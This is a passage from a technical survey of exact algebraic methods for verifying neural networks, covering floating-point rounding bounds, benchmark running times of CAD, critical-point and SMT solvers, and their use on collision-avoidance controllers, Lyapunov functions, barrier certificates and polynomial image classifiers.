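In half precision, the exact answer for this disc is therefore not enough on its own, because the claim is true of the polynomial but the deployed network might still change its class. On the unit disc, the margin of 2 exceeds the rounding bound of 1.06, so the proof also holds for the deployed network. The largest disc that this method can certify in half precision has a radius of about 1.09, compared with the exact radius of 1.2265. Even in single precision, the rounding bound corresponds to a distance of about 0.00002, so digits of the exact radius beyond that precision have no practical meaning.

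Treating each rounding error as a variable between −u and u could give a sharper result, but it would raise the number of variables from two to 12. That is too many for CAD, and other exact methods would need a great deal of computation.

The gap grows with the size of the network. A weighted sum of 784 inputs has a rounding error of up to about 784u times the sum of the absolute values of its terms. The factor 784u is 0.00005 in single precision but 0.38 if the sum is accumulated in half precision. Depth and cancellation then amplify this error, as they do the error from dropped singular values.

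The bound must also hold for every order in which the hardware might add the terms. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks built so that their predictions depend on the order and precision of the arithmetic, and all the verifiers it tested were vulnerable to them. A bound based on the number of operations and the absolute values of the terms holds for any order, but is often larger than the actual error.

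If the margin is too small on part of a region, the deployed program can flag inputs whose scores differ by less than the bound. A small network can also run in exact integer arithmetic, which removes the gap.

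## Measured running times and the network sizes they allow

Berthomieu and colleagues timed their algorithm for finding a point in every region where a polynomial is nonzero. They ran each problem on one processor thread with 1,500 gigabytes of memory and a 25-day time limit. None of the test polynomials came from a neural network, but the times show how large a system of critical equations a symbolic program can solve.

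### Dense polynomials of degree 4

One set of tests used random polynomials of degree 4, the degree of a network with two squared layers. The polynomials had every possible term and coefficients of about 6 bits. The table gives the times in seconds for four programs: the CAD in the computer algebra system Maple, an older critical-point method that samples the set zf = 1, the new method, and the numerical package HypersurfaceRegions. A dash means no answer after 25 days.

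| Variables | Critical points (new method) | CAD | Older method | New method | Numerical package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 108 | 11,000 | 14 | 3 | 84 |
| 5 | 324 | – | 500 | 10 | 110 |
| 6 | 972 | – | 37,000 | 120 | 230 |
| 7 | 2,916 | – | – | 8,800 | 1,100 |
| 8 | 8,748 | – | – | 1,800,000 | 7,400 |
| 9 | 26,244 | – | – | – | 38,000 |
| 10 | 78,732 | – | – | – | 170,000 |

With four variables, CAD took three hours and returned 20,607 sample points, while the new method returned 13. CAD could not handle a fifth variable because the degrees of the projection polynomials grow so quickly. The discriminant of a polynomial of degree 4 has degree 12, the next discriminant can have degree 132, and the one after that 17,292. Five variables require one more projection, which can raise the degree to about 299 million.

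For the new method, each additional variable triples the number of critical points. From five variables to eight, the running time grew by factors of 12, 73 and 205. If running time were proportional to the cube of the number of critical points, it would grow by a factor of 27 each time, and the fourth power would give 81. The increase from seven variables to eight was therefore steeper than the proven bound suggests, probably because the bound does not cover msolve, the program's solver. Solving the critical equations took the most time. The conversion to rational points, which dominates the proven bound, was faster because the very long numbers that the bound allows for rarely occur.

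The library msolve solves a system modulo many primes and combines the results until it can recover the exact fractions. With nine variables, it solved the system modulo some primes but ran out of time before it had enough. The computations for different primes are independent, so they could run in parallel. With 64 threads and perfect scaling, the eight-variable problem would take about eight hours instead of 21 days. If a ninth variable multiplies the time by 27 to 205, the nine-variable problem would take 1.5 to 12 years on one thread and 9 to 67 days on 64.

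Most of this computation concerns points that are not real. For eight variables, the method returned 183 sample points, two for each real critical point and one added at the end, so it found 91 real critical points. The systems it solved to find them, including those on the lower-dimensional slices, can have 13,120 complex solutions in total.

The numerical package was slower than the new method for up to six variables and faster for seven or more. Beyond six variables, its running time grew four- to sevenfold with each added variable. It finished a ten-variable problem in two days, but without a guarantee that it had found every region.

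### Polynomials with few strongly nonlinear variables

The second set of tests used polynomials of degree 12 in which all but k variables appear only up to second order. With D = 12, the earlier bound of 2(D − 1)^k critical points is 2 · 11^k.

| Variables | Strongly nonlinear | Critical points | CAD (s) | New method (s) | Numerical package (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 242 | 260 | 24 | 220 |
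| 12 | 2 | 242 | 20,000 | 31 | 850 |
| 20 | 2 | 242 | – | 110 | 3,300 |
| 50 | 2 | 242 | – | 960 | 200,000 |
| 8 | 3 | 2,662 | 64,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 3 | 2,662 | – | 20,000 | 19,000 |
| 20 | 3 | 2,662 | – | 56,000 | error |
| 8 | 4 | 29,282 | – | – | 480,000 |

The new method took 16 minutes on a problem with 50 variables, two of them strongly nonlinear. It was about 200 times faster than the numerical package on this problem, and CAD did not finish. The older critical-point method ran out of memory on every problem in the table that had 12 or more variables.

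Berthomieu and colleagues also tested dense polynomials of degree 2, which correspond to one squared layer. The new method took 1,200 seconds for 100 variables and 7,300 seconds for 150, even though the critical equations have at most two solutions. CAD took one second for 100 variables and returned four points, because the discriminant of a quadratic polynomial is again quadratic and the degree never grows. For 150 variables, CAD stopped with an error because it produced a list too long for Maple. These times do not apply to robustness claims on a ball, which add a second quadratic polynomial, so that resultants raise the degree. The S-lemma is a better tool for such claims.

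### Polynomials from applications

The third set contained the 13 application polynomials mentioned earlier, each shifted by 2^(−32). They come from computational geometry, computer vision, theorem proving and enumerative geometry, and have four to eight variables and degrees between 4 and 18.

The new method solved nine of the 13, taking between 17 seconds and 2.3 days for each. CAD solved only three, but took at most four seconds for each. The new method needed about five minutes for two of these three. On a similar polynomial from the same source, CAD had no answer after 25 days, while the new method finished in 56 seconds. Since nobody can easily predict which method will be faster, it makes sense to start both.

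The largest system that the new method solved in any experiment had 10,296 critical points. It belonged to this set, so it took at most 2.3 days, whereas the dense polynomial, with only 8,748 critical points, took 21 days.

### Finding a point and proving that there is none

The experiments also used Maple's SMT solver on a simpler problem, deciding whether the polynomial is positive at some point. For five of the seven dense polynomials of degree 4, it found such a point in about a second. The other two took 40 and 430 seconds.

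This is easy because a random polynomial is usually positive on a large part of space. In the running example, B is eventually positive along about 35% of directions from the origin, so ten random inputs far from the origin would include at least one of class c about 99% of the time. One such input is enough to answer the question, so the solver does not have to analyze the rest of the plane.

On a small region, a counterexample can be much rarer. Inputs of class c cover about 0.2% of the disc of radius 5/4 around (−2, 0), so a random search would need about 500 tries on average to find one. The disc of radius 6/5 contains no such input, so a random search there would never end. A solver has to exclude the whole disc cell by cell, and each cell requires computing discriminants and resultants.

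The SMT solver needed between 850,000 and 1,100,000 seconds (10 to 13 days) for each of four theorem-proving polynomials, and every other program failed to finish in 25 days. Berthomieu and colleagues do not say whether the solver found a positive point or proved that there is none. A proof is more likely, because the polynomials come from a theorem whose proof uses sums of squares. Sums of squares are never negative, and a polynomial with the same sign everywhere has no point of the opposite sign.

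The solver's running times were also hard to predict. For the polynomial with 12 variables, two of them strongly nonlinear, the solver had returned no answer after 25 days, while the new method found a point in every region in 31 seconds.

Competition results show a similar gap between finding a solution and proving that none exists. SMT-COMP's *QF_UFNRA (Single Query Track)* (2025) reports on 48 problems that combine polynomial constraints with unspecified functions. The solver Yices2 solved 31 problems that have a solution and 16 that have none, while cvc5 solved 29 of the first kind but only 8 of the second. The sample is small, but the gap is relevant because a robustness certificate is a proof that no solution exists.

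### General-purpose solvers

QF_NRA, the standard collection of polynomial problems without quantifiers, has 12,154 problems. In 2025, Nalbach and colleagues ran four variants of the solver SMT-RAT on it, with a limit of one minute per problem. Each variant solved about 10,160 problems, or 84%. Two of the variants used the weaker form of delineability described earlier. One of these left out the leading coefficients of more than 300,000 polynomials but solved four fewer problems than the original version. Leaving them out probably didn't help because coefficients take almost no time to compute. Discriminants took 55% of the time spent on algebra, and resultants took 5%.

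Describing all the solutions is harder than finding one. Nalbach and Ábrahám tested this task on the same collection, again with a one-minute limit. The covering method solved 9,559 problems and non-uniform CAD solved 9,253. On the problems that both solved, non-uniform CAD examined about 30 times as many cells on the boundaries between other cells. Points on these boundaries often have irrational coordinates, and non-uniform CAD spent 61% of its time isolating roots, compared with 18% for the covering method.

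SMT-COMP (2025), the annual competition for such solvers, ran a track in which the solver has to return a solution that the organisers can check. The QF_NRA part had 2,777 problems and a limit of 20 minutes per problem. SMT-RAT solved 2,090 and cvc5 solved 2,017. SMT-RAT took 11 seconds on average for the problems it solved, so it solved most of them long before the limit. The 2026 rules keep this track.

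These success rates are weak evidence of performance on neural networks, because the collection contains many problems from program verification and theorem proving, where a typical polynomial has few terms. The expanded polynomial of a wide network has nearly all possible terms, like the polynomials in the dense tests, where CAD stopped at four variables.

### Are few inputs enough?

The case for exact certification of networks with few inputs has three premises: running time grows with the number of critical points, this number is small when inputs are few, and solvers can handle about 10,000 critical points.

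The measurements support the link between running time and the number of critical points, but only roughly. Systems with 2,662 and 2,916 critical points took between 8,800 and 56,000 seconds, although the number of variables ranged from 7 to 20 and the degree of the polynomial was 12 in some cases and 4 in others. Systems with 242 critical points took between 24 and 960 seconds. The count predicts the time to within a factor of about 40, and part of the remaining variation comes from the number of variables. More precise predictions are unreliable because, of the two largest solved systems, the one with more critical points took at most a ninth of the time. The count does not predict running times for CAD. The link also fails for networks with infinitely many critical points, which include many networks with a narrow last layer.

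The number of critical points depends on depth as well as on the number of inputs. A wide network with five inputs has at most 484 critical points with two squared layers and at most 22,408 with three. With two inputs, the distance to the decision boundary has D^2 critical points, so the count stays below 10,000 up to D = 100, which allows six squared layers. With three inputs, D can be at most 21 under the same limit, which allows four squared layers.

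The figure of 10,000 is close to the size of the largest system that the new method solved, and solving a system near that size can take three weeks. The method failed at 26,244 and 29,282. Between the measurements for seven and eight variables, the time grew roughly as the number of critical points to the power 4.8. By interpolation, one day on one thread allows about 4,700 critical points, and one hour allows about 2,300. Certifying a thousand test inputs would require a much lower limit than checking a single one.

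So the argument holds for shallow networks with few inputs, provided that the user can wait hours for each answer.

### Estimated sizes

The table applies the limit of 10,000 critical points to wide networks with squared activations and generic weights. It counts the critical points in the search for the nearest boundary point with a formula that Alexandr and colleagues proved. The last column uses the one-hour limit of 2,300 instead.

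| Squared layers | Degree D | Most inputs | Critical points | With one more input | Most inputs in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 4,372 | 13,120 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3,200 | 22,408 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 3 | 3,856 | 57,856 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 1,024 | 31,776 | 2 |
| 6 | 64 | 2 | 4,096 | 258,112 | 1 |

These sizes are estimates, because nobody has timed the new method on networks of these shapes and the interpolation relies on random polynomials of degree 4. Every network in the table has fewer than 4,700 critical points, so lowering the limit from 10,000 to what one thread can solve in a day would not change the third column. Raising the limit to 20,000 would add only one input, in the first row, because the jumps in the fifth column are so large.

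Several things could shift the estimates:

- **The question.** Deciding a single ball is easier than computing the radius, because it splits into one system for the interior and one for the sphere. With two squared layers and eight inputs, these have at most 6,561 and 6,560 solutions, so both stay below 10,000. The interior system does not depend on the test input, so one solution serves every ball.
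- **The number of classes.** With ten classes, each test input requires nine such computations, one for each rival class.
- **The length of the weights.** The test polynomials had coefficients of about 6 bits. Two squared layers with 53-bit weights give coefficients of more than 300 bits, and msolve could then need up to about 50 times as many primes. Rounding the weights to 8 bits before deployment would shorten the coefficients to about 50 bits.
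- **Parallel computing.** More threads reduce the waiting time, but a single additional input can use up the gain from 64 of them.
- **Structure in the network.** The special structures described earlier can lower the count far below the generic one, as they did for the polynomial with 50 variables that took 16 minutes.

Numerical path tracking could extend the range further. Alexandr and colleagues needed less than five seconds for networks with eight inputs and 765 critical points, and HypersurfaceRegions handled ten variables at degree 4. Neither program proves that it has found every solution. Without timings of certified tracking on systems of this size, we cannot tell how many more inputs it would allow.

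## Exact methods tried on trained networks

Researchers have tried exact real algebra on trained networks mainly in control engineering, where networks steer vehicles or help prove that a system is stable. Most of these networks have two to six inputs. Based on the estimates above, computing exact answers is probably feasible at that size if the degree is low.

### Quantifier elimination on a collision-avoidance network

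*Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan, 2019), a paper from the aerospace company Honeywell, applies the program Redlog to a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network has five inputs (the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds), 300 ReLU units in six layers, and five outputs, one score for each possible instruction.

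The goal was to find the exact range of each score over a small box of inputs. The method assigns a variable to the value of each unit, then eliminates every variable except the score. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so the formulas contain no products of variables. The difficulty is the number of cases, because each unit can be on or off.

Redlog could not process the whole network at once, so the engineers worked layer by layer and simplified every unit that stays on or stays off throughout the box. Redlog finished within tens of seconds when six to eight units were undecided, but one more could push the time past 1,000 seconds.

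They also tried a faster approximation that replaces an undecided unit with its range, ignoring how it depends on other units. The table shows how often each method proved that the instruction stays the same for boxes around five test inputs, with a two-hour limit.

| Half-width of the box | Proved with exact ranges | Proved with approximate ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4 of 5, in 21–112 s | 5 of 5, in 16–26 s |
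| 0.01 | 1 of 5, in 75 s | 4 of 5, in 31–65 s |
| 0.025 | none | 1 of 5, in 49 s |

The approximation thus proved more claims at every size. Unlike the approximation, exact elimination could also find how large the half-width can be before a score changes by more than a set amount. The engineers left the half-width free for one input and set the amount at 0.000003 for one score. Redlog returned the exact limit, about 0.0046, in 4.5 seconds.

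### Polynomial safety rules for ReLU controllers

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, also studied ReLU networks, but the conditions they checked are polynomials that come from physics. Their first example is cruise control. The network reads the gap p to the car in front and the rate v at which the gap changes, and chooses the rate a at which v changes. One of the safety rules requires that 0.1 seconds later the gap is still long enough for an emergency stop:

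200(p + 0.1v + 0.005a) > (v + 0.1a)^2.

They used a logic for systems that combine programs with differential equations to prove that a car following the rules never hits the car in front, however long the trip. The remaining task is to prove that the network's choice obeys the rules for every p and v from which an emergency stop is still possible. That claim is a first-order sentence about a single forward pass.

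Their program, N3V, checks the sentence in three steps:

1. It encloses each polynomial condition between piecewise linear bounds.
2. An existing verifier for ReLU networks lists every region of inputs where the network might violate the relaxed conditions. Within such a region no unit switches on or off, so the output is a linear function of the inputs plus a constant.
3. N3V substitutes this function into the original polynomial conditions, and the SMT solver Z3 decides whether the region contains a real violation.

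For example, if a = 10 − v in some region, the rule above becomes 200p + 17.2v + 9 > 0.81v^2. Z3 only has to handle a quadratic inequality in two variables, even if the network has hundreds of units. In the worst case, the running time is exponential in the number of units and doubly exponential only in the number of inputs. Running a CAD algorithm on the whole network would take time doubly exponential in both.

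Teuber and colleagues used N3V to test two cruise controllers, one with 128 ReLU units and one with 256. Each analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds. The larger network produced unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes. After two rounds of retraining on the unsafe regions it had found, N3V proved the network safe except at gaps below 0.08. Six general-purpose solvers, including Z3, dReal and Mathematica, ran out of time or memory or returned "unknown" when given the whole problem directly.

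The second example is a set of eight networks, each with 270 ReLU units, that issue instructions to pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. If the other aircraft flies level, three inputs vary: the relative height, the pilot's own vertical speed and the time until the aircraft meet. N3V proved two of the networks safe, in 0.28 and 0.35 hours. For the other six, it listed all the unsafe regions, between 5,259 and 49,428 per network, in 3.7 to 5.5 hours. In one case, the network reverses an earlier instruction to climb, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

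The exact step was necessary for one of the two safe networks, because the linear bounds alone left possible violations that Z3 then ruled out.

In a third example, a network steered a Zeppelin through random gusts for 30,000 time steps without a crash. N3V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Testing had missed them because the dangerous sequences of gusts are very rare. The analysis took 4.1 hours and confirmed violations in 72 regions. Some of the other flagged regions may be false alarms, because Z3 was limited to four seconds per region.

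### Lyapunov functions with squared activations

A Lyapunov function V acts like energy for a system of differential equations. It is zero at the system's rest point and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every motion. If such a function exists on a region around the rest point, the system is asymptotically stable there, so motions that start close enough to the rest point converge to it.

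In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), Abate, Ahmed and colleagues trained networks with squared activations to be Lyapunov functions and checked them with Z3. The check is exact for polynomial systems because Z3 computes exactly with irrational roots, as *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020) explains.

One of their test systems is

x' = −x + xy and y' = −y,

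where the prime stands for the rate of change. A network with two squared units can compute V = x^2 + y^2. Along the system's motions, this V changes at the rate −2x^2 + 2x^2y − 2y^2. The rate is 150 at the point (5, 5), so V is not a Lyapunov function on the disc of radius 100. Changing one weight to 50 gives V = x^2 + (50y)^2, whose rate is 2x^2(y − 1) − 5000y^2. For y ≤ 1 this is negative except at the origin. For y > 1 it is negative because x^2 < 10,000 on the disc and y − 1 is never more than y^2/4.

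A loop finds suitable weights automatically. Gradient descent trains the network on sample points, and Z3 searches the whole disc for a point that violates the conditions. If Z3 finds one, the loop adds that point and 20 random points near it to the samples and resumes training. With two hidden units and radius 100, the third candidate passed. The loop may run forever, so Abate and colleagues stopped it after 100 rounds and limited verification to 30 seconds. The table gives total times in seconds for this system, with a dash where the loop reached a limit.

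| Radius | 10 units | 200 units | Layers of 5 and 5 | Layers of 100 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 11 | 1.6 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 110 | 22 | 158 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 119 | – | – |
| 500 | 72 | 372 | – | – |

One squared layer without biases computes a quadratic form here, with only three coefficients however wide the layer is. A second layer raises the degree of V to 4 and the degree of its rate of change to 5, and neither of these two-layer networks succeeded beyond radius 50. Larger discs also require more unequal weights. For functions of the form x^2 + (wy)^2, w has to be about half the radius.

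On four systems with two or three variables, restricted to nonnegative values, the method reached radii between 100 and 1,000 in 0.3 to 33 seconds. In the slowest case, Z3 took nearly all the time. A rival method that uses dReal reached radius 1 and had to leave out a small ball around the rest point.

### Why the rest point needs an exact check

V and its rate of change are both zero at the rest point, so the conditions hold only by a tiny margin near it. A solver with a tolerance, such as dReal, cannot confirm the conditions there, so its users commonly exclude a small neighbourhood of the rest point from the check.

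An example from Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *Fossil 2.0*, shows what this can hide. Fossil 2.0 is a tool that trains and checks such functions. The example asks for a Lyapunov function with five squared units on the unit disc, checked by Z3, for the system

x' = y − x^3 and y' = −x.

A squared layer that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere computes V = ax^2 + 2bxy + cy^2. Its rate of change is 2by^2 on the y-axis and −2bx^2 − 2ax^4 on the x-axis. The first expression is negative only if b < 0, but then the second is positive near the origin. No weights make the rate of change negative everywhere except the origin, so an exact solver has to reject every candidate.

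However, a check that excludes the disc of radius 0.1 around the origin would accept V = x^2 − 0.002xy + y^2, because all its violations on the unit disc lie within that smaller disc. The example can succeed with Z3 only under the weaker condition that V never increases. The function x^2 + y^2 satisfies that condition, since its rate of change is −2x^4.

Z3 does not work if the system or the network contains functions such as sines or exponentials. In those cases, *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) uses dReal and covers the neighbourhood of the rest point with a separate argument based on the mean value theorem.

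*A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) gives average times for the method behind Fossil 2.0, which uses both solvers. Proving stability took 0.16 seconds for a two-variable system with a six-unit network, and 2.2 seconds for a three-variable system with an eight-unit network. Proving that every trajectory starting in a given set converges took 39 seconds for another three-variable system, with almost all of that time spent on checking. The largest system has eight variables and took 52 seconds, but its network had activations of degree 1, so Fossil only had to check a linear function. Fossil rounds the weights before each check, so the proof applies exactly to the rounded network.

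### Barrier certificates since 2025

A barrier certificate proves that a system never reaches an unsafe state. It is a function h such that h ≥ 0 at every starting state, h < 0 at every unsafe state, and no motion can leave the set where h ≥ 0.

*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses ReLU networks for h. Like N3V, its method splits the problem into pieces on which h is a linear function w·x + b. Motions cannot leave the set if and only if, on every piece that the boundary crosses, w·f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h = 0, where f(x) is the system's rate of change. For a polynomial system, this condition is a polynomial inequality of the same degree as f, and the equation h = 0 removes one variable.

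They verified 17 networks and refuted seven. The table shows the fastest and slowest case for each system, with the sizes of the hidden layers.

| Variables | Type of system | Fastest case | Slowest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | nonlinear | 32 units, 3.9 s | 96 and 96 units, 774 s |
| 3 | nonlinear | 32 units, 5.3 s | 96 and 96 units, 19,686 s |
| 4 | linear | 8 and 8 units, 7.8 s | 24 and 24 units, 22,571 s |
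| 6 | nonlinear | 8 and 8 units, 348 s | 12 and 12 units, 31,113 s |

With six variables, a network of 24 units took almost nine hours. Ren and colleagues point out that an exact solver such as Z3 would always give a correct yes or no for polynomial systems. But they used dReal for the proofs on all nonlinear systems and numerical optimisation to find violations, so these times don't measure the speed of exact algebra.

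Other recent work does not use solvers for nonlinear formulas. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions. On each simplex they bound the network, its gradient and the system by linear functions, and they split the simplex if the bounds are too loose. Their networks used the hyperbolic tangent, so they could not use Z3. They verified one network in 1.7 seconds, while dReal took 635 seconds, and another in 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 1,820. They also verified a network with 512 hidden units in 145 seconds, but dReal timed out on it.

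The success of newer methods still depends on the type of system. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that verification with a simple network was reliable on a linear system, sometimes succeeded on a polynomial one and failed on a nonpolynomial one.

### Polynomial networks that classify images

Bounds can also handle polynomial networks with far more inputs than any exact method. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, verified image classifiers in which each layer multiplies the previous result by one plus a linear function of the input. The degree therefore rises by one per layer instead of doubling.

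Let g be the score of the predicted class minus that of a rival, on a box where each input z_i lies between l_i and u_i. The method adds to g the term

α·((z1 − l1)(z1 − u1) + … + (zn − ln)(zn − un)).

Each product is zero or negative in the box, so the new function never exceeds g. If α is large enough, the new function is also convex, and gradient descent can find its minimum. If the minimum is positive, the rival cannot win anywhere in the box. Otherwise the program looks for a counterexample. If it finds none, it halves the box along its longest side and repeats the process, a method called branch and bound.

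In the running example, the smallest lead of class c' on the box K around (−2, 0) is 7.75. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −4.25, which is too low to prove that the lead is positive. The method would choose an α of about 8.09, and the convex function then gives a lower bound of about 6.93, so the proof doesn't require splitting K.

The table shows results for networks of degree 2 with 16 hidden units. All the images are ones that the network classifies correctly.

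| Dataset | Inputs | Largest change per input | Proved robust | Counterexample | Undecided | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.013 | 890 | 71 | 0 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.05 | 267 | 682 | 12 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR10 | 3,072 | 1/255 | 277 | 183 | 0 | 1.0 |
| STL10 | 27,648 | 1/255 | 113 | 246 | 3 | 3.6 |

Deciding robustness on a box is NP-complete even for one squared layer, but these boxes are small. If each input can change by at most ε, the convex function lies at most αnε^2 below g. This bound is about 0.05α for CIFAR10 but about 2α for MNIST with ε = 0.05, which helps to explain the undecided cases. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, took 250 seconds on average for the same CIFAR10 problems and ran out of memory on STL10.

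Networks of degree 4 are harder to verify. On CIFAR10 with changes of up to 2/255, the method proved robustness for 16.5% of the test images, and the search for counterexamples showed that at most 30.5% could be robust. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that their method does not scale to high degrees and is still far from able to verify the best deep polynomial networks.

The method is complete only in the limit, because splitting may never end if the smallest lead is exactly zero. In practice, the computed value is also not quite a lower bound, because gradient descent stops slightly above the true minimum. Minimising the tangent plane at the final point could fix this, since the plane lies below the convex function and is easy to minimise on a box.

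*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends branch and bound to networks with many kinds of nonlinear operation. The method splits the ranges of hidden units and chooses good splitting points in advance.

None of these works certifies a bilinear layer inside a language model. For attention layers, Alexandr and colleagues only counted critical points. The S-lemma would be enough to certify a single bilinear layer on a ball, but a claim about the model's output would also have to cover later layers.

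### Is control the right place for exact methods?

Control problems suit exact methods because they often have few variables, and their laws of motion and safety rules are often polynomials. An engineer can also wait hours for a proof that will hold for the lifetime of a controller. Engineers can choose squared activations for a Lyapunov function, because it only has to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions, not fit data.

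Even the exact methods tried on trained networks rely mostly on approximate bounds. N3V calls Z3 only for regions that the linear verifier cannot rule out. The approximate ranges proved more about the ACAS Xu network than the exact ranges did, and the largest barrier networks needed no algebraic solver. The networks that Z3 checked as a whole were mostly quadratic forms in two or three variables.

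Bounds are efficient over most of the input space, where the condition holds by some margin. Exact reasoning is necessary where that margin shrinks to zero, as it always does at the rest point of a Lyapunov function, or where the bounds are too loose to separate a safe action from an unsafe one.

It is still unclear how much slower exact reasoning would be on the larger control problems. Vertovec and colleagues compared their linear bounds with dReal on networks that Z3 cannot handle. A fairer test would run Z3 and the linear bounds on the same certificates with squared activations, for systems with four to six variables.
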